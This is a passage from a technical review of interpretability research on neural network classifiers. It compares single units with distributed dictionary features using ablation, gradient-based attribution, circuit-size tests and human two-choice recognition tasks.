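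Removing a unit slightly improves accuracy on some classes, which can also hide the damage to others. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that classifies sound. Removing 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz affected classification more than removing random neurons did, and accuracy on country and pop music improved.

Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing selective units did less damage than removing other units. Averaging accuracy over classes can't explain the whole result, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and removing a unit that serves only one of them can still lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points. Part of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage may come from depth. Units in later layers were more selective, and removing them did less damage than removing units in early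 layers, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity had no effect within any of them. Depth can't be the full explanation either, since the early layers showed the correlation on their own.

Redundancy is another possibility, since removing one selective unit does little if others carry the same information. A 2018 study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger supports this. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that the study confirmed the original finding for single units, but that selectivity appeared to be beneficial when many units were removed cumulatively.

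### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos saw a deeper problem with removing units from a finished network. Training had adjusted the other units on the assumption that the removed one would be there. Ablation can therefore show that a network uses a selective unit, but not that networks need to learn selective units in the first place. To test that, they changed what training rewards:

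loss = classification error − α × average selectivity of the units

A negative α penalises class selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

A unit with selectivity s responds (1 + s)/(1 − s) times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training produced an average selectivity of 0.35, a ratio of about 2.1, and a test accuracy of 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22, a ratio of about 1.6, and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, and accuracy was no different from ordinary training. Accuracy was worse than with ordinary training only when selectivity fell to about 0.10 or less.

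Lowering selectivity did not make the other networks more accurate, but it did little harm. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 points. In a network similar to VGG16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. ResNet18 became less accurate even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 its accuracy was only about 25%.

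The penalty applied only to units, so training might have moved the selectivity into directions spread over many units. To check this, the researchers compared the networks using canonical correlation analysis, a method that ignores rotations of a layer's axes. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from one another, which a rotation alone would not have produced. The researchers also searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, near the output, where it hardly changed. In those layers, directions could be about as selective as in ordinary networks even when the network had been trained to have unselective units.

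The experiment shows that classifiers can be accurate without strongly class-selective units. Ordinary networks may still use theirs, because a network trained under a penalty may solve the task in a different way. The result also isn't evidence against units that detect snow or wheels, since a detector shared by many classes already has a low selectivity score and the penalty would barely affect it.

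### What a probe can read and what the network needs

Probing shows the same gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the units that best let a probe identify a class are also the ones the network needs to recognise it. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into four bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by average activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They trained a probe on each group. Separately, they set all the units in the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and for eight in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

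Probes worked well both on groups of units that responded much more to the class than to other classes and on groups that responded much less. But removing the groups that responded much less did not affect how well the network identified the class. Zero ablation probably explains some of this. If a unit is always inactive when a certain bird appears, a probe can use that to recognise the bird, but setting the unit to zero on pictures of that bird changes nothing. Mean ablation would switch the unit on. Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in their CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps for this reason.

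In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, removing a group in any layer lowered the rank by no more than 60 places. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in the other two networks several other groups also mattered.

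Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only a weak link between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it because they grouped active and inactive units together. This is plausible given how the 2018 index defines selectivity. A unit that averages 0.2 on one class and 0 on the rest gets the maximum score of 1, although removing it takes very little activation out of the layer. A unit that averages 10 on one class and 8 on the rest scores only 0.11. Hayne and colleagues instead used the difference between the averages, which is 0.2 for the first unit and 2 for the second.

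However, setting a very active group to zero removes a longer vector than setting a quiet one to zero. The study did not correct for this, so some of the damage may reflect the length of the vector removed rather than how efficiently the network uses it.

### Units that work against each other

All these experiments equate a unit's importance with the drop its removal causes, but removing a unit can also raise a score. If a unit in the layer before the logits has activation 2 and its weights are 1 for "dog" and −1 for "wolf", removing it lowers the dog logit by 2 and raises the wolf logit by 2. Such opposing effects could explain why a network gets better at some classes when it loses a unit.

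Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, studied groups of units in trained networks rather than single units. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and builds on several of his earlier preprints, so others need to confirm the results.

In the first of the relevant experiments, Shu took a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of pets and slightly altered either the animal or its background. He calculated how much each of the 512 final channels contributed to the resulting change in the logit for the network's original answer. He then added up the contributions of the channels with positive weights (P) and of those with negative weights (N), and compared them:

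R = (P + N)² / (P² + N²)

R is above 1 if the two groups push the logit in the same direction and below 1 if they push it in opposite directions. It is 0 when they cancel completely. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 give R = 1/13, or about 0.08.

Across 444 photographs, R averaged 1.089 for changes to the animal and 0.906 for changes to the background. In 266 of them, the groups partly cancelled the effect of the background. This cancellation could help a classifier ignore backgrounds that its units still respond to, but the average effect is small. For a single edit, R = 0.906 would mean that one group cancelled about 5% of the other's contribution. The result also depends on the grouping. When Shu applied the same formula to the 512 channels separately, R averaged 9.26 for the background, because channels whose weights had the same sign mostly reinforced one another.

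A second experiment tested whether the role of a group of units depends on the output being measured. Shu used one set of bird photographs to choose two groups of 384 units in a vision transformer, then tested them on 264 other photographs. He altered the background and reduced one group's response to the alteration by 10%. He then measured how strongly the alteration still affected two logit margins, American coot minus brambling and black swan minus ruffed grouse.

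| Group weakened | Change in the effect on coot − brambling | Change in the effect on swan − grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +0.00019 | −0.00011 |
| Group B | −0.00008 | +0.00041 |

On average, group A had been reducing the background's effect on the first margin and increasing its effect on the second, while group B did the opposite. Both margins came from the same run of the network, so a change in the units' activity can't explain the difference. Whether such a group supports or opposes the background's influence therefore depends on the margin.

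The evidence for this is statistically clear but limited. The average changes are a few ten-thousandths of a logit, and only 97 of the 264 photographs individually showed group A's pattern, while 115 showed group B's. Shu had also selected each group because weakening it increased the effect on its own margin, so the two negative results are more informative. An earlier attempt, in a different layer and with groups of neighbouring units, had found no clear cancellation on new photographs. Cancellation appeared in that layer only after he replaced the neighbouring units with units scattered across the layer.

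## Direct comparisons of reliance on units and on distributed features

The ablation experiments on single units compared units with one another or, in one case, with random directions. Testing whether a classifier relies more on distributed features requires comparing units with directions that an algorithm has fitted to the layer's activations. Colin and colleagues made this comparison for ResNet50 in 2024 and reported that the network relied more on the fitted directions. In the 2026 version of their paper, they used a different measure and reported no significant difference for ResNet50.

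### One network, two results

The study pairs each of 80 ResNet50 units, spread over 43 layers, with a dictionary element from the same layer. In the 2024 version, the researchers ablated every unit and every element and averaged the drop in the logit over the 300 images that most activated that unit or element. Removing an element lowered the logit more than removing a unit did in the later three of ResNet50's four groups of layers, and the gap grew with depth. In the earliest group, the elements' effect was not significantly larger.

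They compared the scores with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the units and elements together and checks whether one kind tends to rank higher. The result was z = −5.86 (p < .001). If the test covered 80 units and 80 elements, a randomly chosen element had a larger drop than a randomly chosen unit about 77% of the time.

In the 2026 version, Colin and colleagues scored each feature by gradient × input, subtracted each unit's score from its partner's, and used a t-test to check whether the average difference was zero. They also added VGG16, with 80 units from 11 layers. The tests covered 78 pairs in ResNet50 and 77 in VGG16.

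| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet50 | ResNet50 and VGG16 |
| Measure | drop in the logit after ablation | gradient × input |
| Test | ranks of all units and elements | average difference within pairs |
| ResNet50 | elements higher in three of four groups of layers (p < .001) | mean difference 0.0002 (p = 0.36) |
| VGG16 | – | mean difference 0.002 (p = 0.001) |
| Claim | the model relies more on distributed features | models rely "no less" on dictionary elements |

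The analysis also has a different role in the argument. In 2024 it was a separate reason to prefer distributed features, since it suggested that the network depends on them more. The 2026 paper is mainly about which features people can understand, and the researchers require only that the directions they show to people be "demonstrably involved in the model's decisions". Elements can meet that requirement without outscoring units.

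Colin and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, authors can address reviewers' concerns by reducing their claims, but this general policy isn't evidence that reviewers asked for this particular change.

### What "no less" can mean

A non-significant difference does not show that two things are equal. If the ResNet50 test was two-sided, its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.0002 to 0.0006, which is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for units to a somewhat larger one for elements.

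Whether those numbers are small depends on a typical unit's score. A difference of 0.0002 would be 1% of the units' average if that average were 0.02, but if it were 0.0002, the elements would score twice as high as the units. Even then, the test could fail to detect the difference because the pairs vary so much. The same p-value implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.002, ten times their mean. So the unit must have outscored the element in many pairs, and the element must have outscored the unit by far more than 0.0002 in many others.

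The VGG16 result is clearer, with an interval of about 0.001 to 0.003 in favour of the elements. If elements mattered more because they involve more units, ResNet50 should have shown the larger gap, since its elements are less axis-aligned than VGG16's. The results are only a hint against this explanation, because the two networks differ in many other ways, including the size of their logits and activations.

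### Why the gap might have disappeared

The elements may well have done better in 2024 because each of them occupies many units, as in the four-unit example. But size alone can't explain why the gap disappeared. In a linear network, ablation to zero and gradient × input give identical scores, so an element that benefits from its size under one measure benefits just as much under the other.

Redundancy may explain why the two methods disagree. In the earlier max-pooling example, it produced a wide gap between the unit and the element under ablation but no gap under gradient × input. If redundancy is the explanation, the 2024 ablation result was correct in that removing the element would harm the decision more than removing the unit, and gradient × input hides this difference by overestimating the importance of units.

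Saturation would also hide a real gap by giving both features scores near zero. Saturation is plausible here because the researchers looked at the images on which each feature was most active, where the later layers are most likely to receive more evidence than the classification requires.

The ablation result could instead be partly an artefact. Removing elements may have disrupted the later layers more than removing units did. If the researchers rebuilt the activations from the other nine codes, the dictionary's reconstruction errors also contribute to the drops for elements but not to those for units.

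The statistics changed too. Suppose that elements outscore their partners by 1 in eight pairs and fall short by 8 in a ninth. The average difference is zero, so a t-test would detect no difference. A test based on ranks would give the ninth pair much less influence. But the move to matched pairs should have made a real gap easier to detect, because it removes differences between layers that affect both partners alike.

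Finally, the 2026 test averages over all layers. If elements still had an advantage in late layers and a disadvantage in early ones, the average could be close to zero.

The two published results can't distinguish between these explanations, because they differ in both the measure and the test. They are evidence against another explanation, that gradient × input is just inaccurate in early layers. Fel and colleagues found that importance estimates, including gradient × input, were generally more faithful towards the end of the network, which is where the 2024 gap was widest. If inaccuracy in early layers were the only problem, the late layers should still have shown a gap large enough to affect the average.

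Colin and colleagues justify gradient × input by citing the same work by Fel and colleagues, but that work did not rank elements against units. A fairly small experiment would fill this gap by applying both measures to the same pairs, analysing both sets of scores with both tests, and reporting the results layer by layer. Removing random directions of matching length would then show how much of the ablation gap comes from disruption.

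### What the pairs compare

Both partners in a pair come from the same layer, so a difference between them can't be due to depth or to the number of units in the layer. Colin and colleagues defend the pairing as a fair one-to-one comparison. But the pairing procedure treats the two partners differently, in ways that matter more for reliance than for the question the researchers designed it to answer.

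The researchers paired each unit with whichever of ten NMF elements was most often the strongest on the unit's 300 most activating images. They therefore chose elements for their dominance within a small dictionary, but chose units to be representative. A stricter comparison would choose units for dominance too, using whichever unit in the layer was most often the strongest on those 300 images.

The selection rule does not require the element to involve the unit. Suppose a unit responds weakly to grass, and its top 300 images are mostly photographs of dogs on lawns. NMF extracts whatever explains most of the layer's activity on those images, which may well be the dogs. The chosen element could then have almost no weight on the unit it is paired with. A larger logit drop for that element would show that dogs matter more than grass for the label "dog", but not whether the code is local or distributed.

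The small size of the dictionary also gives elements a head start. On any one image, the ten codes rebuild the activation vector up to an error e:

a = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + u₁₀d₁₀ + e

If we multiply each entry on both sides by the logit's slope with respect to that unit and add up the results, the left side becomes the total gradient × input of all the units, and the right side becomes the total for the ten elements plus the error's share. The two sides are equal however nonlinear the later layers are, because all the slopes are taken at the same point. In a layer of 512 units, if the error's share is negligible and the total isn't zero, the average element's score must be about 51 times the average unit's, because the same total is divided among ten elements instead of 512 units.

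This makes the 2026 result for ResNet50 more surprising than it first appears. It may be partly because the researchers tested units on the images where they are most active, which put the units' scores far above the layer's average. Positive and negative scores may also have cancelled, both within a layer and between pairs. The size of the gap does not directly show whether the network relies more on one kind of code, since learning 100 elements instead of ten would have cut the average element's share to a tenth.

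The rule for choosing elements affected another result in the study. In an appendix to the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues describe an alternative rule, which selected the element that was most often the strongest across 2,900 images, including 400 that barely activated the unit. With that rule, people did not recognise the elements' patterns significantly better than the units' patterns. The researchers kept the original rule after further analysis, but the reliance comparison could depend just as much on the choice of rule.

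A dictionary for the whole layer would avoid several of these problems. The 80 small dictionaries do not combine into one description of any layer, so we can't use them to tell how many elements account for a decision, or whether that number is smaller than the number of units. Colin and colleagues suggest learning dictionaries from full layer activations in future work, but to study interpretability rather than reliance.

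*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares units in AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, with the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Units did worse than principal components on two measures of completeness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. This supports the case for distributed features. In the same architecture, randomly rotated axes matched fewer concepts than units did, but the two findings are compatible because principal components are fitted to the activations and random axes are not. However, the first few principal components capture as much of the variation as possible, which gives them an even greater advantage over single units than NMF elements have.

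### Aircraft parts that barely matter one at a time

Sharma's study of an aircraft classifier, which identified 92.2% of test photographs correctly, used a much larger dictionary. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 elements on the classifier's last stage, which has 768 channels at each of 49 positions. The SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, so its errors were far smaller than those reported for NMF on ResNet50.

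Sharma chose eight elements by hand for their recognisable and varied patterns, such as landing gear, the windows of business jets and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most, then either blurred part of the photograph or set the element's code to zero. The table gives averages over the eight elements. The drops for suppressed elements are relative to an intact reconstruction.

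| Intervention | Drop in the true-class logit | Drop in the margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the element's most active patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 patches around it | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches elsewhere | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the element at that patch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the element everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
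| Suppress a random element everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

The blurring results show that the elements mark parts of the image that the classifier relies on. Yet removing an element from all 49 positions lowered the logit by only about a fiftieth as much as blurring the larger region did. Removing the most influential of the eight elements, which responded to the wings and engines of Boeing 747s, lowered the logit by only 0.237. Removing the element for the fairings under an airliner's wings lowered it by 0.012.

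The lack of changed predictions is weak evidence that the classifier does not rely on individual elements, because a prediction changes only if the margin falls below zero, and the classifier was very confident on these photographs. Blurring a single patch reduced the margin more than five times as much as suppressing an element did, but changed only 1.5% of predictions. An element could therefore contribute to every prediction even if suppressing it changed none of them. The logit drops are more informative, and they are small but clearly larger than the drops for random elements.

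Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over many elements and positions. The measurements support the claim about positions. After this stage, the classifier averages the activations over all 49 positions. If the remaining layers are roughly linear, the effect of suppressing an element everywhere, divided by the effect of suppressing it only at its peak, equals its total activation divided by its peak activation. This ratio is 0.098/0.007, or about 14, so a typical element was active well beyond the one patch that best illustrates it.

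The part about elements is harder to establish. Blurring a region changes all the layers and can affect thousands of elements at once, so it removes much more than the one pattern a person sees there. If the effects of elements added up, about 46 elements with the average effect measured here would match the effect of blurring the larger region. Those could be 46 separate pieces of evidence, such as the shape of a window, its spacing and the curve of the fuselage. They could also be near-duplicates, because a large dictionary can split one pattern among several elements. In that case, the evidence is more spread out in the dictionary than in the classifier. Suppressing related elements together, which Sharma proposes as future work, would help tell these cases apart.

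Because Sharma did not remove individual channels, the study can't show whether the classifier relies more on elements than on units. It does show that a dictionary element can have a recognisable pattern without the decision depending on it. Comparing the study with the 2024 result for ResNet50 also shows how much dictionary size can matter, since one of ten elements has to account for a large share of a layer, while one of 8,192 may account for very little. The eight elements were chosen for their appearance, so other elements in the same dictionary could be more influential.

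### A challenge from language models

Comparing how many features are needed avoids some of these difficulties. The researcher keeps only the most important units, or only the most important elements, and counts how many are needed to preserve the network's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that units performed as well as SAE elements.

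Their main test was subject–verb agreement. The model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". The score m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, the researchers ranked the features by estimated importance on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. On 40 new pairs they then calculated

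faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every feature has its average activation. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 4.5, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring this ratio close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

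The choice of units greatly affected the size of the circuits. Each layer of a language model contains a small network, the MLP, which expands its input into a long list of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result into a shorter output. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of that output as the units. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Their explanation, the same one given earlier for ReLU layers, is that the nonlinear function acts on each hidden activation separately but not on the entries of the output.

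When the researchers estimated importance with integrated gradients, the SAE elements still gave somewhat smaller circuits than the hidden units. They then switched to RelP, which fixes parts of the nonlinear functions at their current values so that the rest of the network behaves linearly, and then multiplies activations by slopes. With RelP, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the gap in circuit size between units and SAE elements closed.

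Here too, a change of measure removed an advantage of dictionary elements. Unlike in the ResNet50 case, Arora and colleagues used the estimates only to choose the circuits, and then judged every circuit by ablation in the original model. A poor estimate could make a circuit larger than necessary, but it couldn't make a bad circuit look faithful. The smaller circuits found with RelP therefore show that integrated gradients had underestimated the units' importance.

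Comparing circuits by their number of elements also puts units at a disadvantage, if anything. Each SAE element may be spread over many units, so a circuit of 200 SAE elements can draw on far more of a layer than a circuit of 200 units. This makes the equal result more impressive for units. However, the SAEs described the MLP outputs and other parts of the model, not the hidden activations, so a better dictionary might still outperform the units.

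A second experiment showed that single units can have large effects. The researchers asked the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For most of the questions, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital by changing the activation of one unit that an automatic description had linked to state capitals.

### Would the result hold for image classifiers?

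There are good reasons to expect some of it to hold. The units that Colin and colleagues tested in ResNet50 and VGG16 come before or after a ReLU, which acts on each channel separately, so they are more like the hidden activations than the MLP outputs. De Varda and colleagues also noted that unit axes had a clearer advantage over random axes in convolutional networks than in language models. In the VGG16 trained on scenes, keeping 20 of the 512 units in one layer preserved most of the network's ability to recognise a ski resort.

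The problem with the MLP-output comparison could also arise in vision research. The channels in the last stage of Sharma's classifier hold a running sum of the blocks' outputs, and no function acts on them one at a time. If someone compared elements with those channels, the channels might do badly for the same reason that the MLP outputs did. It would be fairer to compare elements with the hidden channels inside the blocks.

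There are equally good reasons for caution. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 MLPs, whereas most layers of ResNet50 have between 64 and 512 channels. In a network with that many units, unrelated patterns don't have to share them as much. Arora and colleagues also suggest that the design of recent language models encourages sparse activations, particularly through gated MLPs. In a gated MLP, one set of activations controls how much of another gets through, and ResNet50 has no such gates.

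The tasks differ as well. Choosing between "is" and "are" depends on one grammatical property, and the test sentences follow a few templates. An ImageNet classifier has to separate 1,000 categories in photographs where the same object appears at different sizes, from different angles and against different backgrounds. The ski resort result came from a two-way task, and those 20 units were almost useless for telling all 365 scene classes apart. The study also covered only half of the comparison, because it did not learn a dictionary for the same layer and count how many elements would have had the same effect as the 20 units.

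## Whether people understand distributed features better than units

Colin and colleagues' case for dictionary elements now rests mainly on how well people recognise the elements' patterns. They measured this by adapting a task that another group had designed for a different purpose. People can sometimes solve the task without understanding the feature.

### One trial of the two-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test whether synthetic images, made by adjusting pixels until a unit responds strongly, help people understand that unit. They reasoned that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict which of two new photographs activates it more.

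In an example from Colin and colleagues' version of the task, the participant sees nine photographs on the right of the screen that strongly activate a dictionary element in ResNet50, and nine on the left that barely activate it. Two new photographs, the queries, appear between the panels. The one of a yellow tram strongly activates the element, and the other does not. The participant has to work out what the photographs on the right have in common and pick the query that shares it, which is the tram. Guessing would give the correct answer half the time.

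In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, ten people did this for channels of InceptionV1. They chose correctly in 92% of trials when the reference images were photographs and in 82% when they were synthetic. Without reference images, they were close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, but people were also faster and more confident with them. Later studies of units and dictionary elements relied on photographs.

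The raw percentages make people's understanding look better than it is, because guesses are right half the time. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 92% then means they know the answer in 84% of trials, and 75% means they know it in half.

### What a correct answer can show

The task measures visual coherence and requires people to recognise the pattern in a new image. Researchers usually interpret features by looking at the images that activate them most, so the task is a fair test of whether that method works.

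But a feature can pass the test and still be polysemantic. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and to cars, and the right panel shows five dogs and four cars. If one query is a car and the other is a flower, the participant will pick the car without needing to know why dogs and cars belong together. Accuracy drops only when the images are so mixed that neither query clearly matches them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore scores two properties separately. "Clarity" is how easy it is to see a common theme in a feature's example images, and "polysemanticity" is whether the images contain several distinct meanings.

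The task doesn't require participants to name the pattern, so they can succeed by matching a texture they couldn't describe. Borowski and colleagues also took the queries from the photographs with the highest and lowest activations, to give people the best possible chance. Their 92% is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a measure of how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

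### Units in nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 people. They tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet to recent vision transformers, using at least 84 randomly chosen units from each network and about 30 people per unit. When the references were photographs, people scored about 80% on every network.

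The researchers then made the task slightly harder for ResNet-50 and for a version of it trained on images with captions. They kept the reference images but took the queries from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. These queries still activated the unit more than 99% of other photographs did, but accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy with synthetic references, already low, fell close to chance. Units that people had understood well in the easier version were not reliably easy to understand in the harder one.

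The researchers checked whether the harder queries came from a second, unrelated pattern that the references didn't show. They found that the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top to suggest one. This doesn't rule out a mixture, because two patterns could activate a unit over the same range. But the result fits Gale and colleagues' finding that the Monarch unit's top 60 images gave a misleading impression of all the images below them.

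Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units in all nine networks, and they say they assumed that features align with units. They find people's better-than-chance scores somewhat encouraging, but add that the scores don't rule out other ways of encoding features. People averaged 80% on units, but they might score much higher on distributed features.

### Eighty units and eighty dictionary elements

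Colin and colleagues tested this by running the task on both kinds of feature, using the 80 pairs per network already described. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the responses of the 392 who passed their checks. Each person saw only units or only dictionary elements, with a different feature in each of the 40 trials.

| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Units | Gap in points |
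|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 |
| II: ResNet50, control for semantic category | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
| III: VGG16, control for semantic category | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and all three gaps are statistically significant. With the same correction for guessing as above, people in Experiment II knew the answer in about 70% of the trials with elements and 52% with units.

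The unit score in Experiment I is also close to the 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues reported for ResNet-50. The two studies used slightly different units because dictionary learning needed non-negative activations, so Colin and colleagues took some units from a neighbouring layer.

The way the researchers chose photographs probably made the elements look worse. For each unit, they collected 2,900 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs: the 2,500 that activated the unit most and the 400 that activated it least. They took the unit's reference images from the two ends of this ranking. For the element, they re-ranked the same 2,900 photographs by the element's activation. They had chosen this pool to suit the unit, so it may not have included the photographs that best illustrate the element.

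Another part of the study's design favoured the elements. Photographs that produce similar activations across a whole layer tend to look alike, and selecting each element for its dominance favours conspicuous patterns over subtle ones. This may be why the elements' advantage was no longer significant under the alternative selection rule in the 2024 version.

The significance tests also compare participants rather than features, so they show that other people would probably find these 80 elements easier than these 80 units. They are weaker evidence about whether another 80 pairs would give the same result, which depends on how much the gap varies from pair to pair.

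### Does the advantage grow with depth?

Colin and colleagues report that the benefit of dictionary elements increases in deeper layers. Accuracy for elements correlated with layer depth at 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The evidence for this is weak, though it would make sense if later layers combine more patterns per unit. The correlation is significant for elements and not for units, but that does not show that the two correlations differ. If the two sets are treated as independent, with about 80 features in each, the difference has a p-value of roughly 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.3 in VGG16. Depth also explains only 12% to 14% of the variation in the elements' scores. A direct test would correlate depth with the gap within each pair.

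### Choosing the photograph that isn't a monkey

Colin and colleagues ran Experiment II because they noticed a shortcut in the original task. In one trial, it was easier to see that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys than to find the pattern itself, so a participant could reject the monkey and answer correctly without learning anything about the feature. This can happen whenever the photographs on the two sides show different kinds of things.

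To remove the shortcut, the researchers searched the 400 weakly activating photographs for nine whose ImageNet labels matched those of the strongly activating ones. If there weren't enough, they moved up to a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning, and repeated this up to four times. For example, if a feature responds to spotted coats and the right panel shows Dalmatians, the left panel might show other dogs. The participant then has to notice the spots, because both panels show dogs. The search failed for only one unit, which the researchers dropped from both conditions.

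The gap between elements and units nearly doubled with the control, whereas it should have shrunk if the shortcut had produced the elements' advantage in Experiment I. The gap grew by 4.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3, so the growth is probably real but could be small. The score for units fell by 2.6 points, slightly more than the combined margin of error of about 2.2, and the score for elements rose by 1.6 points, which is within its margin. The shortcut may therefore have helped people more with units than with elements.

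After looking through the trials by hand, however, Colin and colleagues concluded that the control had only partly succeeded. It works less well the more closely a feature is tied to one class, as their own example of the original problem shows. A unit that responds to fish scales will respond to most fish, so the photographs that activate it least will include few fish to put on the left. The search may then have to widen to a category as broad as "animal", and a panel of dogs would again give away the answer.

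### Sixty per cent with uninformative references

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026), four of the same researchers measured how well people can do the task by elimination. They repeated the original task with two of the networks from Zimmermann and colleagues' study. In one version, they replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about the feature, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

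Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants), both clearly above chance. The researchers explain this by saying that people used the weakly activating photographs to work out what the feature did not represent. If those photographs are full of corn and one query shows corn, the other query is probably right. Borowski and colleagues' test without references could not have revealed this, because it removed the weakly activating photographs along with the strongly activating ones.

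Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher by this measure.

The reversal is less certain than the baselines. Subtracting the baselines does not account for how much each model could improve. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (57.5%), and ViT-B/32 gained 26 of about 46 (56.9%), so the two are about equal by this measure. The combined error of the four measurements is also about as large as the difference between the two gains. The experiment is good evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but weak evidence for the opposite ranking.

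Units and dictionary elements may also have different baselines, and nobody has reported the same test for both kinds of feature. If people could reach 60% on elements by elimination but only 55% on units, subtracting the baselines would erase the gap in Experiment I. The baselines of the two networks differed by 6.4 points, which is more than the gap in Experiment I or in VGG16 but less than the 8.9-point gap in Experiment II.

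Elimination probably doesn't explain all of the elements' advantage in ResNet50, since matching the semantic categories made elimination harder and the gap did not shrink. It is harder to rule out as the full explanation in VGG16, because the gap there is half as large and Colin and colleagues tested that network only with the control, so we can't tell how the control affected the gap. Running both conditions again with uninformative photographs on the right would show how much of each gap remains.

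### Asking where and what

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the two-choice task with two others that offer no wrong answer to eliminate. In both, participants study nine photographs that activate a feature, heatmaps showing where the feature is active in those photographs, and a synthetic image. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph or describe the feature in a few words.

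The researchers score the descriptions in two ways. An image-and-text model estimates how well a description fits the photographs, and a language model measures how similar different people's descriptions are. The second score comes closer to testing polysemanticity than the two-choice task does, because if a unit responds to both dogs and cars, one participant may write "dog" and another "car", which lowers the score.

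For the clicks, the researchers wanted chance to mean the same thing for every feature. They take the percentile p of the clicked point among all the points in the heatmap, and the percentile m of the heatmap's average value. The score is

0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a point of average activation therefore scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. The new scale removes the elimination shortcut, but the average score from random clicking still depends on the feature. A random click lands below the average activation with probability m and scores 0.25 there on average. Otherwise it scores 0.75 on average, so the overall mean is 0.75 − 0.5m. If a feature is active in one small spot, so that 80% of the points lie below the average, random clicking averages only 0.35.

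The researchers applied these tasks to the elements of sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. They did not test single units, so the results can't show whether the dictionary elements' advantage over single units also holds on these tasks.

### Replacing people with a similarity model

Human experiments are too expensive for testing every unit in a network. In *Identifying interpretable visual features in artificial and biological neural systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues proposed an automated measure of interpretability and checked it against a large database of human judgements. They hoped to find meaningful directions that don't line up with single units.

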